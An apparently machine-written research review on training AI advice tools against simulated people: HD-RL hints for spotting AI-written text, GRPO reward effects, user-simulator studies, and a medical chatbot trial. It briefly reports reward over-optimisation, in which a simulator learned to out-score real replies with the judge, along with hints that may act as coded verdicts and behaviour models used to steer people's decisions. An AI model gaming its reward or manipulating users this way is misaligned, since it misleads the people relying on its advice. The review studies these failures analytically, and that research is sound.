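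Exaggeration helped because the advice was more accurate than people's own judgments and they used it too little. On the paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their score. Band and colleagues had the opposite aim for linguistic calibration, which was to give readers an accurate sense of how far to trust a text. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. A doctor who sees 96% when the real figure is 90% might skip a test that the real figure would justify.

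The optimisation could adjust only two numbers, so it also had few ways to exploit mistakes in the model of people. A language model has many more ways to do this because it can write any sentence.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same records. "Impressionable" means that people's responses depend on how a system presents its advice. The system chooses whether to ask a person to reconsider, what confidence to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It can adapt without retraining when the penalty for using people's time changes. Gao, Pang and colleagues refitted the two-part model of behaviour and used its output both to train the system and to test it. On the sarcasm task, the simulated accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 73.3% for adjusting the displayed confidence alone. The system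 achieved this mostly by leaving people out, asking them to reconsider in only 10% of cases even when there was no penalty for doing so.

That test had no new human participants, so it shows only that the system learned to do well against the simulator. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on how faithful the simulator is. In another experiment, they used no simulator because they had 159 radiologists' recorded assessments of chest X-rays, made with and without AI help, and could look up how each option had turned out. This works when a system picks from a few options that people have already tried, but not when it writes new advice, which nobody has reacted to yet.

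### Collecting reactions to hints

Shu and colleagues' method, HD-RL, aims to choose the explanations that maximise the expected value of the action a person takes after reading them. In their experiment, that value is the share of readers who correctly decide whether a human or an AI wrote a short text.

Half the texts were Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words from before ChatGPT's release. For the other half, GPT-5.4 summarised each post and then wrote a new one from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real user. The researchers used 60% of the texts for recording human decisions, 25% for reinforcement learning and 15% for the final trial. Each post stayed in the same group as its AI rewrite.

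The explanations were lists of two to six hints that all began "Look for", including one about run-on sentences. The hints never gave a verdict, because Shu and colleagues wanted people to go back to the text and check for the feature, and worried that a verdict would anchor people's judgment. Three leading models each wrote hints for every text, and the researchers kept the two sets that differed most.

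Visitors to a public research website then judged the texts with these hints beside them and saw the right answer after each decision. They made the 21,263 decisions mentioned in the first section, about four per pairing of text and hint set. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts, because they tended to answer "human".

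The hints probably contributed to this. The models that wrote them often pointed out informal or emotional language, which suggests a human author, even when the text came from an AI. People judged AI texts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints used words such as "balanced" or "polished", but only 37.3% of the time when the hints pointed to human-sounding features. The texts also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, but a simulator can learn this kind of pattern.

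### Predicting the decision

To build the simulator, the researchers had Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, read each text together with its hints. The 5,120 numbers in Qwen's last layer encode what it has just read, and the researchers trained five small networks to predict from these numbers how likely a person was to answer "AI". The simulator averages their predictions. The researchers left Qwen itself unchanged because a model that large could overfit to 21,000 decisions.

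The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions on texts it hadn't seen. Shu and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score from always predicting the most common response to each pairing of text and hints. The ceiling is below 100% because people disagree about the same pairing, and the simulator doesn't know who is answering.

The simulator looks almost perfect by this comparison, but the ceiling is too high because the researchers calculated it from the same four or so responses it was supposed to predict. If everybody had flipped a coin, four flips would all match one time in eight, split three to one half the time, and split evenly three times in eight. The most common response would then match about 69% of the flips, although nobody can predict a fifth flip more than 50% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a ceiling of 72.9% from four responses corresponds to at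 most about 67% accuracy in predicting a new person's decision.

That is lower than the simulator's own score, so the two figures can't both measure how predictable a new person is. The formulas in the paper's appendix use one target response for each pairing, so the 71.0% may reflect something closer to the majority's response. Either way, the small gap between 71.0% and 72.9% is poor evidence that the simulator has almost nothing left to learn.

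A better sign comes from a simulator that Shu and colleagues trained on the texts without the hints. It was 60.8% accurate, only slightly better than always predicting "human", which was people's answer about 60% of the time. The simulator that saw the hints therefore got nearly all of its useful information from them, and they are the only thing that training can change.

### From a prediction to a reward

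Let *q* be the simulator's predicted chance that a person decides correctly after reading a text and its hints. The reward is

reward = 1 + log *q*, but never less than −5

If the simulator predicts that 51% of people will be right, the reward is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If it predicts 64%, the reward is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The floor matters only when *q* is below about 0.25%, and it stops a few extreme predictions from dominating training.

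Another copy of Qwen 3.6 wrote the hints. For each text, it wrote eight sets, which the simulator scored for GRPO. Besides GRPO's usual penalty for drift, the researchers subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word), so an extra 100 tokens had to raise *q* from about 58% to 64% to offset the penalty.

The logarithmic reward in the previous section discouraged a model from making readers overconfident. GRPO largely removes this protection because it divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose the model writes two sets of hints, one that leads 90% of people to answer "AI" and another that leads 99% to that answer.

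| Who wrote the text | Reward for the 90% hints | Reward for the 99% hints | Advantages after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | 0.89 | 0.99 | −1 and +1 |
| A human | −1.30 | −3.61 | +1 and −1 |

The original rewards favor the more persuasive hints only if an AI wrote at least 96% of such texts, but rescaling lowers that threshold to just over half. This suits the stated objective, since accuracy is highest when everyone gives the more likely answer. But a developer who wanted people to keep realistic doubts couldn't rely on the logarithm to ensure that.

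Shu and colleagues suggest comparing the logarithmic reward with a reward equal to *q*. For a single text, both rewards rank the hints in the same order.

### The trial with 693 people

The final trial used 678 new texts and hints from four versions of Qwen. Each of the 693 participants saw hints from only one version, and together they made 7,455 decisions. The three comparison versions had different rewards:

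- **Synthetic decisions.** The researchers repeated the whole HD-RL procedure, but with 21,263 decisions from Qwen playing a participant in place of the human ones.
- **Verifiable reward.** The model wrote hints followed by its own verdict, and a program rewarded it if the verdict was right.
- **Preferences.** Qwen judged which of two sets of hints was better, and the model learned to write hints like the winners.

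The percentages below are estimates of how often people were right, adjusted for differences between participants and between texts.

| Training of the hints | Human-written texts | AI-written texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Synthetic decisions | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Verifiable reward | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Preferences | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |

HD-RL's 8.6-point lead over synthetic decisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Most of the lead comes from the AI-written texts. People given the other three kinds of hints still mistook more than half of these texts for human writing, and HD-RL largely corrected that error.

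The comparison with synthetic decisions is the most informative because only the source of the decisions differed. Qwen playing a participant was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than real people, and its answers to the same text and hints hardly varied. The simulator trained on these answers learned to predict them very well, but it was modelling simulated participants who could already recognise AI writing and didn't need the help that real people needed.

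The verifiable reward produced a model whose own verdicts were right 85.7% of the time, but people reading its hints did little better than chance. The proposal starts from this problem. The program checked only the verdict, so training did not reward the model for writing hints that a person could use.

The preference result is weaker evidence because the judge was a language model, while developers usually train on people's preferences. The model preferred hints that pointed to human authorship for 83.6% of the AI-written texts, which would have reinforced the mistake people were already making. Human judges might have chosen better, although Shu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the explanations people liked weren't the ones that helped them most.

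The groups also varied surprisingly in size. HD-RL had 230 participants, preferences 208, synthetic decisions 136 and the verifiable reward 119. Shu and colleagues attribute this to random assignment, but equal odds would almost never produce such uneven groups. Either the odds weren't equal, which would be harmless, or more people left some groups before making a decision, which could have made the groups differ in skill or patience. Participants in every group judged 10 to 12 texts on average, so there is no sign that one group was much keener than another.

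### What the trial leaves open

No group in the trial judged the texts without hints. The results therefore show that HD-RL's hints were better than the other hints, but not how much HD-RL's hints improved on people's unaided accuracy. Some of HD-RL's lead might be due to the other hints making people less accurate.

Other research suggests that unaided accuracy would have been close to chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly identified AI-written personal profiles 50% to 52% of the time. If the same held for these Reddit posts, HD-RL's hints would have added more than ten points. But people can also improve at this task from feedback alone. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of texts to 254 Czech speakers and told half of the participants after each pair whether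 they were right. The participants who got this feedback became significantly more accurate. Since Shu and colleagues' volunteers also learned the answers as they recorded their decisions, a fair comparison group without hints would need the same feedback.

It is harder to say how the hints worked, because their wording could give away a verdict even though they never stated one. In one AI-written post from the trial, a supposed student asked for help with a final project. HD-RL's hints directed readers to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", while the preference-trained hints mentioned "natural conversational flow". For a post by a real unemployed graduate, HD-RL's hints pointed to "grammatical awkwardness". A reader could use any of these phrases to guess whether a person or an AI wrote the post, without looking at the post itself.

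Training would be expected to produce this. In the recorded decisions, people did far better on AI texts when the hints had an AI-sounding slant, and the simulator rewarded whatever went with right answers. The reward was the same whether a reader checked the post for balanced disclaimers or treated the phrase as code for "AI". Feedback would make such a code easier to learn, because a person who sees the word "calibrated" followed by the answer "AI" a few times will soon be able to answer without reading the post.

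The hints may also have taught people something true, since neatly balanced sentences can be a real sign of AI writing. A reader who learns to notice them might do better later without help. Shu and colleagues could separate these possibilities by asking some people to judge from the hints alone and testing others without hints afterwards. The difference matters because Li and Yin showed in 2024 that designers can also use a learned model of behaviour to steer people towards any decision the designers choose.

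The trial also doesn't show how accurate the simulator remained during training. Shu and colleagues report how often people were right with the finished hints, but not how often the simulator predicted they would be. If it had predicted 65%, the proposal's third premise, that predictions stay accurate under optimisation, would look strong. If it had predicted 90%, the model would have learned to exploit the simulator heavily and still performed better. Training lasted only three passes through the texts, and a longer run would give the model more opportunity to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

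The study tested only one task with two possible answers, and few participants had much at stake. The researchers could also check outcomes without extra effort, which is rarely possible with real decisions.

### What the simulator saved

Shu and colleagues don't estimate how much human effort the simulator replaced, so the following is our own estimate from their figures. The reinforcement learning stage used 25% of 4,520 texts, or 1,130. With eight sets of hints for each text and three passes,

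1,130 × 8 × 3 ≈ 27,000 sets of hints to score

27,000 × 3.9 decisions each ≈ 106,000 human decisions

The website collected about 5,300 decisions a month, so this would have taken 20 months. The simulator needed about a fifth as many decisions, which took four months to collect.

This estimate depends heavily on the number of decisions per set of hints. With one decision per set, the total would be 27,000 decisions, which would take about five months, hardly longer than it took to build the simulator. Each score would be either right or wrong, and much noisier, but training can tolerate some noise. The saving on a single training run of this size was therefore between slight and fivefold.

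Paying people would also have been quicker than waiting for volunteers. Vodrahalli and colleagues spent about $600 on their 7,871 decisions, or about 8 cents each. At that rate, 106,000 decisions would cost about $8,000. The real cost would be higher, because reading a post and several hints takes longer than looking at a painting, but a well-funded developer could easily afford it.

The case for simulation gets stronger as training runs get larger. DeepSeek-AI used about 5.3 million scores to train R1-Zero, 200 times as many as HD-RL needed. If each score took 3.9 human decisions at 8 cents a decision, one run would cost more than $1.6 million, and training would have to pause after every batch while people made the decisions. Developers also usually train a model more than once, and each run with a different setting would need new human decisions, while the simulator could score it for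 almost nothing. Even a small run might be unaffordable without a simulator if the decisions had to come from experts such as clinicians, whose time costs far more than a crowdworker's.

### Recording less, or nothing at all

Collecting people's reactions to advice is the expensive part of HD-RL, and two related methods avoid it. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trained simulated students of chess, English writing and mathematics. For chess, it fine-tuned a small language model on 100,000 records pooled from 100 players, then specialised copies of it to 30 individuals. The copies predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted with the player's history.

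They then used the pooled simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, the simulated student chooses a new move, and a chess engine measures the improvement. The simulator therefore only has to predict how the student responds. Experienced players rated the resulting tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and found no misleading errors in 90.5% of its comments, compared with 71.6% for the other tutor.

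But the records showed only what players did on their own, not how they reacted to a tutor. A language model therefore wrote the comments in the training data, and the correct response was always the engine's top move. So the simulated student learned to do what a good comment suggests, which real students often fail to do. The reward also included separate scores for teaching style and for describing the board correctly, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked. The score for describing the board correctly could account for much of the improvement in accuracy. The raters judged only the comments, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's chess improved.

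*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors, Guo and Hullman, with HD-RL, uses no model of human behaviour. It trains a tool to read a document and pick out facts that an existing recommendation has missed. For example, if a vision model has estimated a patient's risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, the tool looks in the radiologist's report for anything that should change the estimate. The reward is how much better the best possible decision would be with those facts than without them, as calculated by a statistical model fitted to past cases. This assumes a reader who makes perfect use of whatever the tool provides.

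Real people fall short of this, but the tool still helped them. Guo and colleagues had 232 people judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and showed all of them an existing recommendation. People were right 49.8% of the time with no further help, 60.9% when they also saw the tool's facts, and only 48.2% when they saw a trained model's direct prediction instead of the facts, even though the prediction contained the most useful information. People don't always use an answer they are given, so HD-RL's hints may have needed to do more than reveal a verdict.

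The 11-point improvement over people without the tool's facts is at least as impressive as HD-RL's lead over its closest rival, and it required no recorded decisions. The two results can't be compared directly, because the tasks and comparison groups differed. A trial that used each reward to train hints for the same texts would show how much a tool gains when its training accounts for how real readers differ from ideal ones.

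## Whether training with simulated users carries over to real ones

Shu and colleagues' simulator only had to predict one of two answers, but much advice comes through conversation. For example, a patient describes a symptom, the tool asks how long it has lasted, and the patient answers vaguely or changes the subject. A conversation simulator has to write every patient message, and an unrealistic early message affects everything that follows.

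Researchers can judge such a simulator in two ways. *Resemblance* is how closely its messages and the outcomes of its conversations match those of real people. *Usefulness* is how much better a tool serves real people after training with it. Resemblance is easier to measure because researchers only need to compare two sets of conversations, whereas to measure usefulness they have to train a tool and then recruit people to try it. But the proposal depends on usefulness, which in turn depends on *transfer*, the extent to which gains made with a simulator appear with real people.

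### How a role-played user differs from a person

Lin and Tomlin's *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes five faults that appear when a developer simply prompts a language model to act as a user.

A model that plays a beginner in linear algebra can already do linear algebra. In their examples, the simulated student understood any explanation immediately, corrected the tutor when an explanation was subtly wrong, and then proved a graduate-level theorem. A tutor trained with this student succeeds with good and bad explanations alike, so it doesn't need to learn what confuses people.

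Models can also draw on everything in a conversation, whereas people can keep only a little in mind. A simulated programmer can take in a 10,000-line code change at once, but a real one needs it in smaller pieces, in an order that helps them understand it. Training a tool only with simulated programmers therefore doesn't reward it for being brief or for choosing what the reader should see first.

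Simulated users are too compliant as well. Developers train chat models to be helpful, and the models stay helpful when they play a patient. A simulated patient given an age and a list of symptoms reports everything, often before the doctor asks. Real patients forget things, don't know which details matter, or prefer not to mention them. An adviser trained only with forthcoming patients doesn't learn to ask good questions.

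The fourth fault is that simulated users lack stable beliefs. Several models have kept answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, even though they could explain how to compare decimals. People are inconsistent too, but more predictably. They give in to convenience, resist ideas that threaten their identity, and sometimes yield to a good argument. If a simulated user changes its position because of a quirk of wording, an adviser can't learn from it how to persuade a skeptical person, such as a clinician who has already settled on a diagnosis.

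Finally, a simulated user has no stake in the outcome. Lin and Tomlin describe one that was told to buy the best entry-level espresso machine and accepted the first reasonable suggestion. A real buyer imagines scrubbing the machine every week and wonders whether a cheaper model would be worth the trouble. A shopping adviser trained on the simulated buyer never learns to ask about these concerns.

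A developer can instruct the simulated patient, for example, "don't mention this symptom unless asked". Lin and Tomlin doubt that this will work on a large scale, because someone has to think of every rule, and it would be about as easy to tell the doctor model to ask more questions. A smaller model doesn't solve the problem either, because its limitations differ from a person's.

### Changing only the simulator

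Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much these faults matter for training. They trained copies of a small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with. In the main experiment, every simulator was a version of the same 14-billion-parameter model.

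The simplest simulator was given a goal and told to act as a user. The second started with a real person's message and role-played the rest of the conversation. The third also played an assigned personality, such as someone impatient. The researchers trained the fourth, a fitted simulator, to reproduce the user's side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with OpenAI's models.

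In each practice conversation, the simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise, that the assistant had to infer. After at most five exchanges, two other language models scored the assistant's performance in the conversation from 0 to 10. The average of their scores was the reward for GRPO.

Next, 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued from it for at least five turns. If people had no preference between two assistants, each would win 50% of the time.

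The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained by role-play. The uncertainty ranges for these two results exclude 50%.

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for a good reply. Three language models graded the replies.

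| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins over untrained assistant, judged by models | Wins over untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-played throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-played with an assigned personality | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fitted to real conversations | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

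Some of the fitted simulator's advantage comes from its practice conversations opening with real messages, which those with the simplest role-played user did not. Adding real openings to role-play raised the checklist score by 3.0 points, more than a third of the 7.9-point gap between the simplest simulator and the fitted one. The human study compared only those two simulators, so it can't show how much people gained from realistic follow-ups alone. WildBench requests also come from the same source as the fitted simulator's training data, which probably favors the fitted simulator.

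Scores from the simplest role-played user would have misled a developer who relied on them. Tested with that user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training, and the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored almost the same, 88.7. Tested with the fitted simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. This gap was not just because one assistant had trained with that simulator, since a second fitted simulator, based on later conversations, gave scores of 73.0 and 82.8. The 20-point improvement in simulation had produced no detectable improvement for real users, and testing with a different simulator gave some warning of this.

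A larger simulator helped mainly when it was fitted rather than role-played. Assistants trained with fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of checklist items. The assistant trained with the best role-played simulator scored 57.7%. When the researchers replaced that simulator's model with a newer one of the same size, the score was 57.5%, and with one more than twice as large it was 59.2%. The researchers suggest that a larger fitted model imitates real users more accurately, while a more capable role-player only writes more fluently. Role-play may still gain a little from size, since the assistant trained with the largest role-player beat the one trained with the newer, smaller role-player in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. People didn't judge any of the assistants in this part of the study.

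The experiment is good evidence that realistic simulated users matter in training, but it doesn't show that training with them improves people's decisions. Models supplied the reward, and participants chose the reply they preferred while writing, so their choices couldn't turn out to be right or wrong. They often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as personal and well organised. Those qualities are good in a writing partner but don't guarantee sound advice. The assistant's advantage on WildBench was also largest in open-ended work, at 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. There was no clear difference in mathematics or coding, where a good reply depends less on the user.

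### Role-played users that did help

Training with simulated users has sometimes carried over to real ones. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* (2025) trains an assistant to consider how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation. The assistant tries several replies and continues the conversation from each one with a simulated user. A reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow it. The scores cover whether the user reached their goal, how efficient the conversation was, and how engaging a judge model rated it. A clarifying question can therefore receive a high reward even though it delays the answer.

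In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM did better than both an assistant trained to make each reply good on its own and one prompted to ask questions. Compared with the better of these two, it raised the average rating of the document by 0.12 points and of the interaction by 0.14, and it saved people 129 seconds.

Suh and colleagues list CollabLLM among the systems trained with a role-played user, and they based their human study on its design. Their result doesn't contradict CollabLLM's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Microsoft's CollabLLM study tested whether it helps to reward a reply for its later effects, and a role-played user was good enough to show that it does. The study didn't include an assistant trained with a more realistic simulator, so it doesn't show how much better such an assistant would have done.

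The clearest success for role-play is *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, in which M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before it requests an image from an image generator. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a model write a short request from what remained. A role-played user who could see the full description answered the assistant's questions. The assistant then wrote its own full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

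When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 78.2% of the details after training, compared with 27.7% before. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as the 14.8% before training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

Then 76 people tried to recreate photographs with the trained and untrained assistants, answering questions for as long as they liked. The final image matched the photograph more closely than an image made from the person's first request, by an average of 0.0160 on a similarity measure with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per photograph instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, but they read and wrote more words in total because each exchange was longer.

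This simulator's task was easy because it only had to report facts about a picture, which doesn't require beliefs, doubts or a stake in the outcome. M R and colleagues also instructed it not to volunteer anything, which dealt with the one fault that would have ruined the exercise. The reward came from checking specific hidden details, so the assistant couldn't earn it just by sounding helpful. The result supports Lin and Tomlin's suggestion that a partial imitation of a user may be enough.

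The simulator was wrong in other respects. The researchers modelled impatience as a random limit on the number of answers, but real people stopped sooner when the assistant was better, perhaps because they felt they had said enough. Training with impatient simulated users didn't help. In tests with impatient users, the assistant trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained on patient users. The benefit of training was also smaller with people, probably in part because they answered so few questions. Across several similarity measures, the trained assistant's advantage was 0.014 to 0.034 with people, compared with 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation.

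A simulator can be useful even when its messages are very different from a person's. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a robot agent that asks its user for help in identifying a target object. The simulated user's answers averaged 30.2 words and the real user's averaged 4.3, but the agent succeeded on 29 of 50 tasks with the simulated user and 27 with the real one. Most of the small drop came from answers too short to distinguish the target from similar objects.

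In both of these studies, the person had a definite thing in mind and only had to describe it. The studies therefore cover how a tool learns about the user's situation when giving advice, but not how the user decides what to do with the tool's answer.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The most thorough measurement of how closely simulated users resemble real ones comes from customer service. In tau-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, a simulated customer makes a request, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and the agent handles it using a company's database and rules. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent throughout.

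Their index of resemblance runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures. Four describe the customer's behaviour: their style, how much information they give at once, how they express doubt or seek clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. The best simulator, a prompted DeepSeek model, scored 76.0.

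The simulated customers were too polite and too thorough. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. This made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the easiest one.

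Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct these habits by describing them in the prompt. On 50 tasks, this moved some behaviours closer to people's, but the model's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, but it supports Lin and Tomlin's doubts about hand-written rules.

One result seems at first to contradict Suh and colleagues. Developers had specifically trained four of the 31 simulators to act like users or other people, and these four scored only 46.9 to 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, learned from WildChat users in much the same way as the fitted simulator that worked well in the writing study. It scored 62.0, while GPT-5.1 with a prompt scored 73.5.

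Zhou and colleagues blame poor instruction-following. A simulated customer in tau-bench has to follow a detailed brief, and the specialised models often couldn't. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent being tested completed fewer tasks with these simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' incompetence rather than to realistic difficulty. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary prompted Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 69.5.

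The training data is probably part of the problem, because a simulator fitted to one kind of conversation may simulate another kind poorly. Suh and colleagues point out that WildChat users chat about whatever they like, while a tau-bench customer has a fixed goal and a structured request to work through. Their simulator had learned to write messages from a one-line goal and the conversation so far, and they expected it to struggle with tau-bench's long instructions.

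The two studies are therefore compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulators resembled real users on a task that none of the four specialised simulators had been suitably trained for, and they didn't train an agent with any of them. The missing experiment is to train a simulator on customer-service conversations, use it to train an agent, and test that agent with real customers. Zhou and colleagues had suitable conversations but kept them for testing, because a simulator trained on them would have had an unfair advantage in the comparison.

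An average can also hide which people a simulator fails to represent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates across levels of difficulty was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with the simulator wouldn't have seen that the agent succeeded less often with the second group.

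The causes of failure also differed between simulated and real conversations. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and found the agent at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. In most of the real failures, the user misunderstood the task, was ambiguous, or did only part of what the instructions asked. An agent trained with these simulated customers would get relatively little practice at catching such mistakes.

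Another of their findings is less convincing. Tasks that the agent had never completed in simulation were easier with people in the United States, where the success rate was 30.8%. But the researchers rated each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs. If the true success rate of a task is 20%, the agent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The agent therefore probably failed some of these tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in a second set of simulated runs too.

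### Simulated patients and a medical decision

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated people reach the same decisions as real people after taking advice, which none of the studies above did. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the problem. Doctors had agreed on the answers beforehand. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search.

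The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the full descriptions. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. This was well below their rate when given the full description, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The share that included a relevant condition fell even more between the conversations and people's final answers, from about 69% to less than 34.5%, because people often didn't use a correct suggestion the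 chatbot had given them.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told the model that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, so they made the chatbots look far more helpful than they were.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which problems people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one problem than on another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on the choice of care, compared with the 10 points expected from a perfect simulation. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. Both estimates are uncertain because there were only ten problems.

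Simulated patients' choices also varied less than real people's. The researchers ran ten simulated patients for each combination of problem and chatbot, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. If a tool's practice conversations were this uniform, every attempt in a group would earn the same score for most of these problems. Under GRPO, the tool would then learn nothing from them, even though real patients still needed help with them.

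This is the most relevant evidence against role-played users for judgment-support tools, because it measures decisions and has an outcome check. But the participants were imagining an illness, the chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out symptoms. The researchers also tried only one prompt for the simulated patient and didn't fit a simulator to their records of what real participants said and chose, though the 1,800 recorded consultations now make that possible.

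### Training a simulator to pass for a person

Prompting seems to be a poor way to get realistic users, and a simulator that simply imitates recorded messages may do badly in new situations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tried reinforcement learning on the simulator itself. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a judge model a person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one by that person and one by the simulator. The judge gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

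reward = (the smaller of *s* and 5, minus 1) / 6

Scores of 6 and 7 earn no more reward than a 5. In early experiments without this cap, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones, which is a form of over-optimisation.

In a test, 360 people each tried to pick the real reply from a pair. They chose the Turing-RL simulator's reply 57% of the time in conversations with chatbots and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, compared with 49% and 41% for a simulator that had only learned to imitate recorded replies. The improvement on Reddit is what the researchers wanted, since 50% means that people can't tell the difference. The chatbot result is harder to interpret, because imitation alone had nearly reached 50% and Turing-RL overshot it, which the cap was meant to prevent.

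A convincing reply also may not be a typical one. Suppose a third of real patients ignore a chatbot's advice. A simulated patient who always follows it could still pass for a person in every message by using natural, slightly careless language. The judge sees only one pair of replies at a time, so the test doesn't measure how often people comply, which matters more than wording for predicting uptake.

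Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, instead had a judge explain in words what was wrong with a simulated reply. The simulator used the criticism to try again, and training taught it to produce better replies without the criticism. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 on six of ten benchmarks, including both tests of user simulation. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4, 0.56 to 0.57, at reproducing the mistakes schoolchildren make in mathematics. A simulated student would need this ability most to stop understanding every explanation immediately.

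Neither group trained an assistant with its simulator, so the usefulness of both is unknown. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) does train assistants with its simulator. The simulated user rates each reply during the conversation, and the assistant learns to raise the average rating. Assistants trained this way satisfied more items on a set of checklists than assistants trained with other simulators. But a Gemini model marked the checklists, and simulated users can give overly generous ratings. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the customer-service agent, it rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again.

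## Whether simulation solves the verification problem or moves it

When a simulated user rates an assistant too generously, training rewards the assistant for work that real people would mark down. A developer can correct this after comparing the simulator with people. But a simulator is only worth having if it saves the developer from consulting people about every piece of advice, so the developer has to trust it between comparisons. The main objection to the proposal is that this trust has no basis:

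1. During training, the reward is only as good as the model of people that produces it.
2. The developer checked that model on old advice, which people had already reacted to.
3. Training produces new advice, which nobody has reacted to.
4. The check therefore lapses for the very advice that the tool will give.

If this is right, simulation only moves the verification problem. Instead of checking whether a piece of advice helps people, the developer has to check whether a model correctly predicts how people would respond to it, and no program can do either. A second model used to check the first would need checking in the same way, and so on without end.

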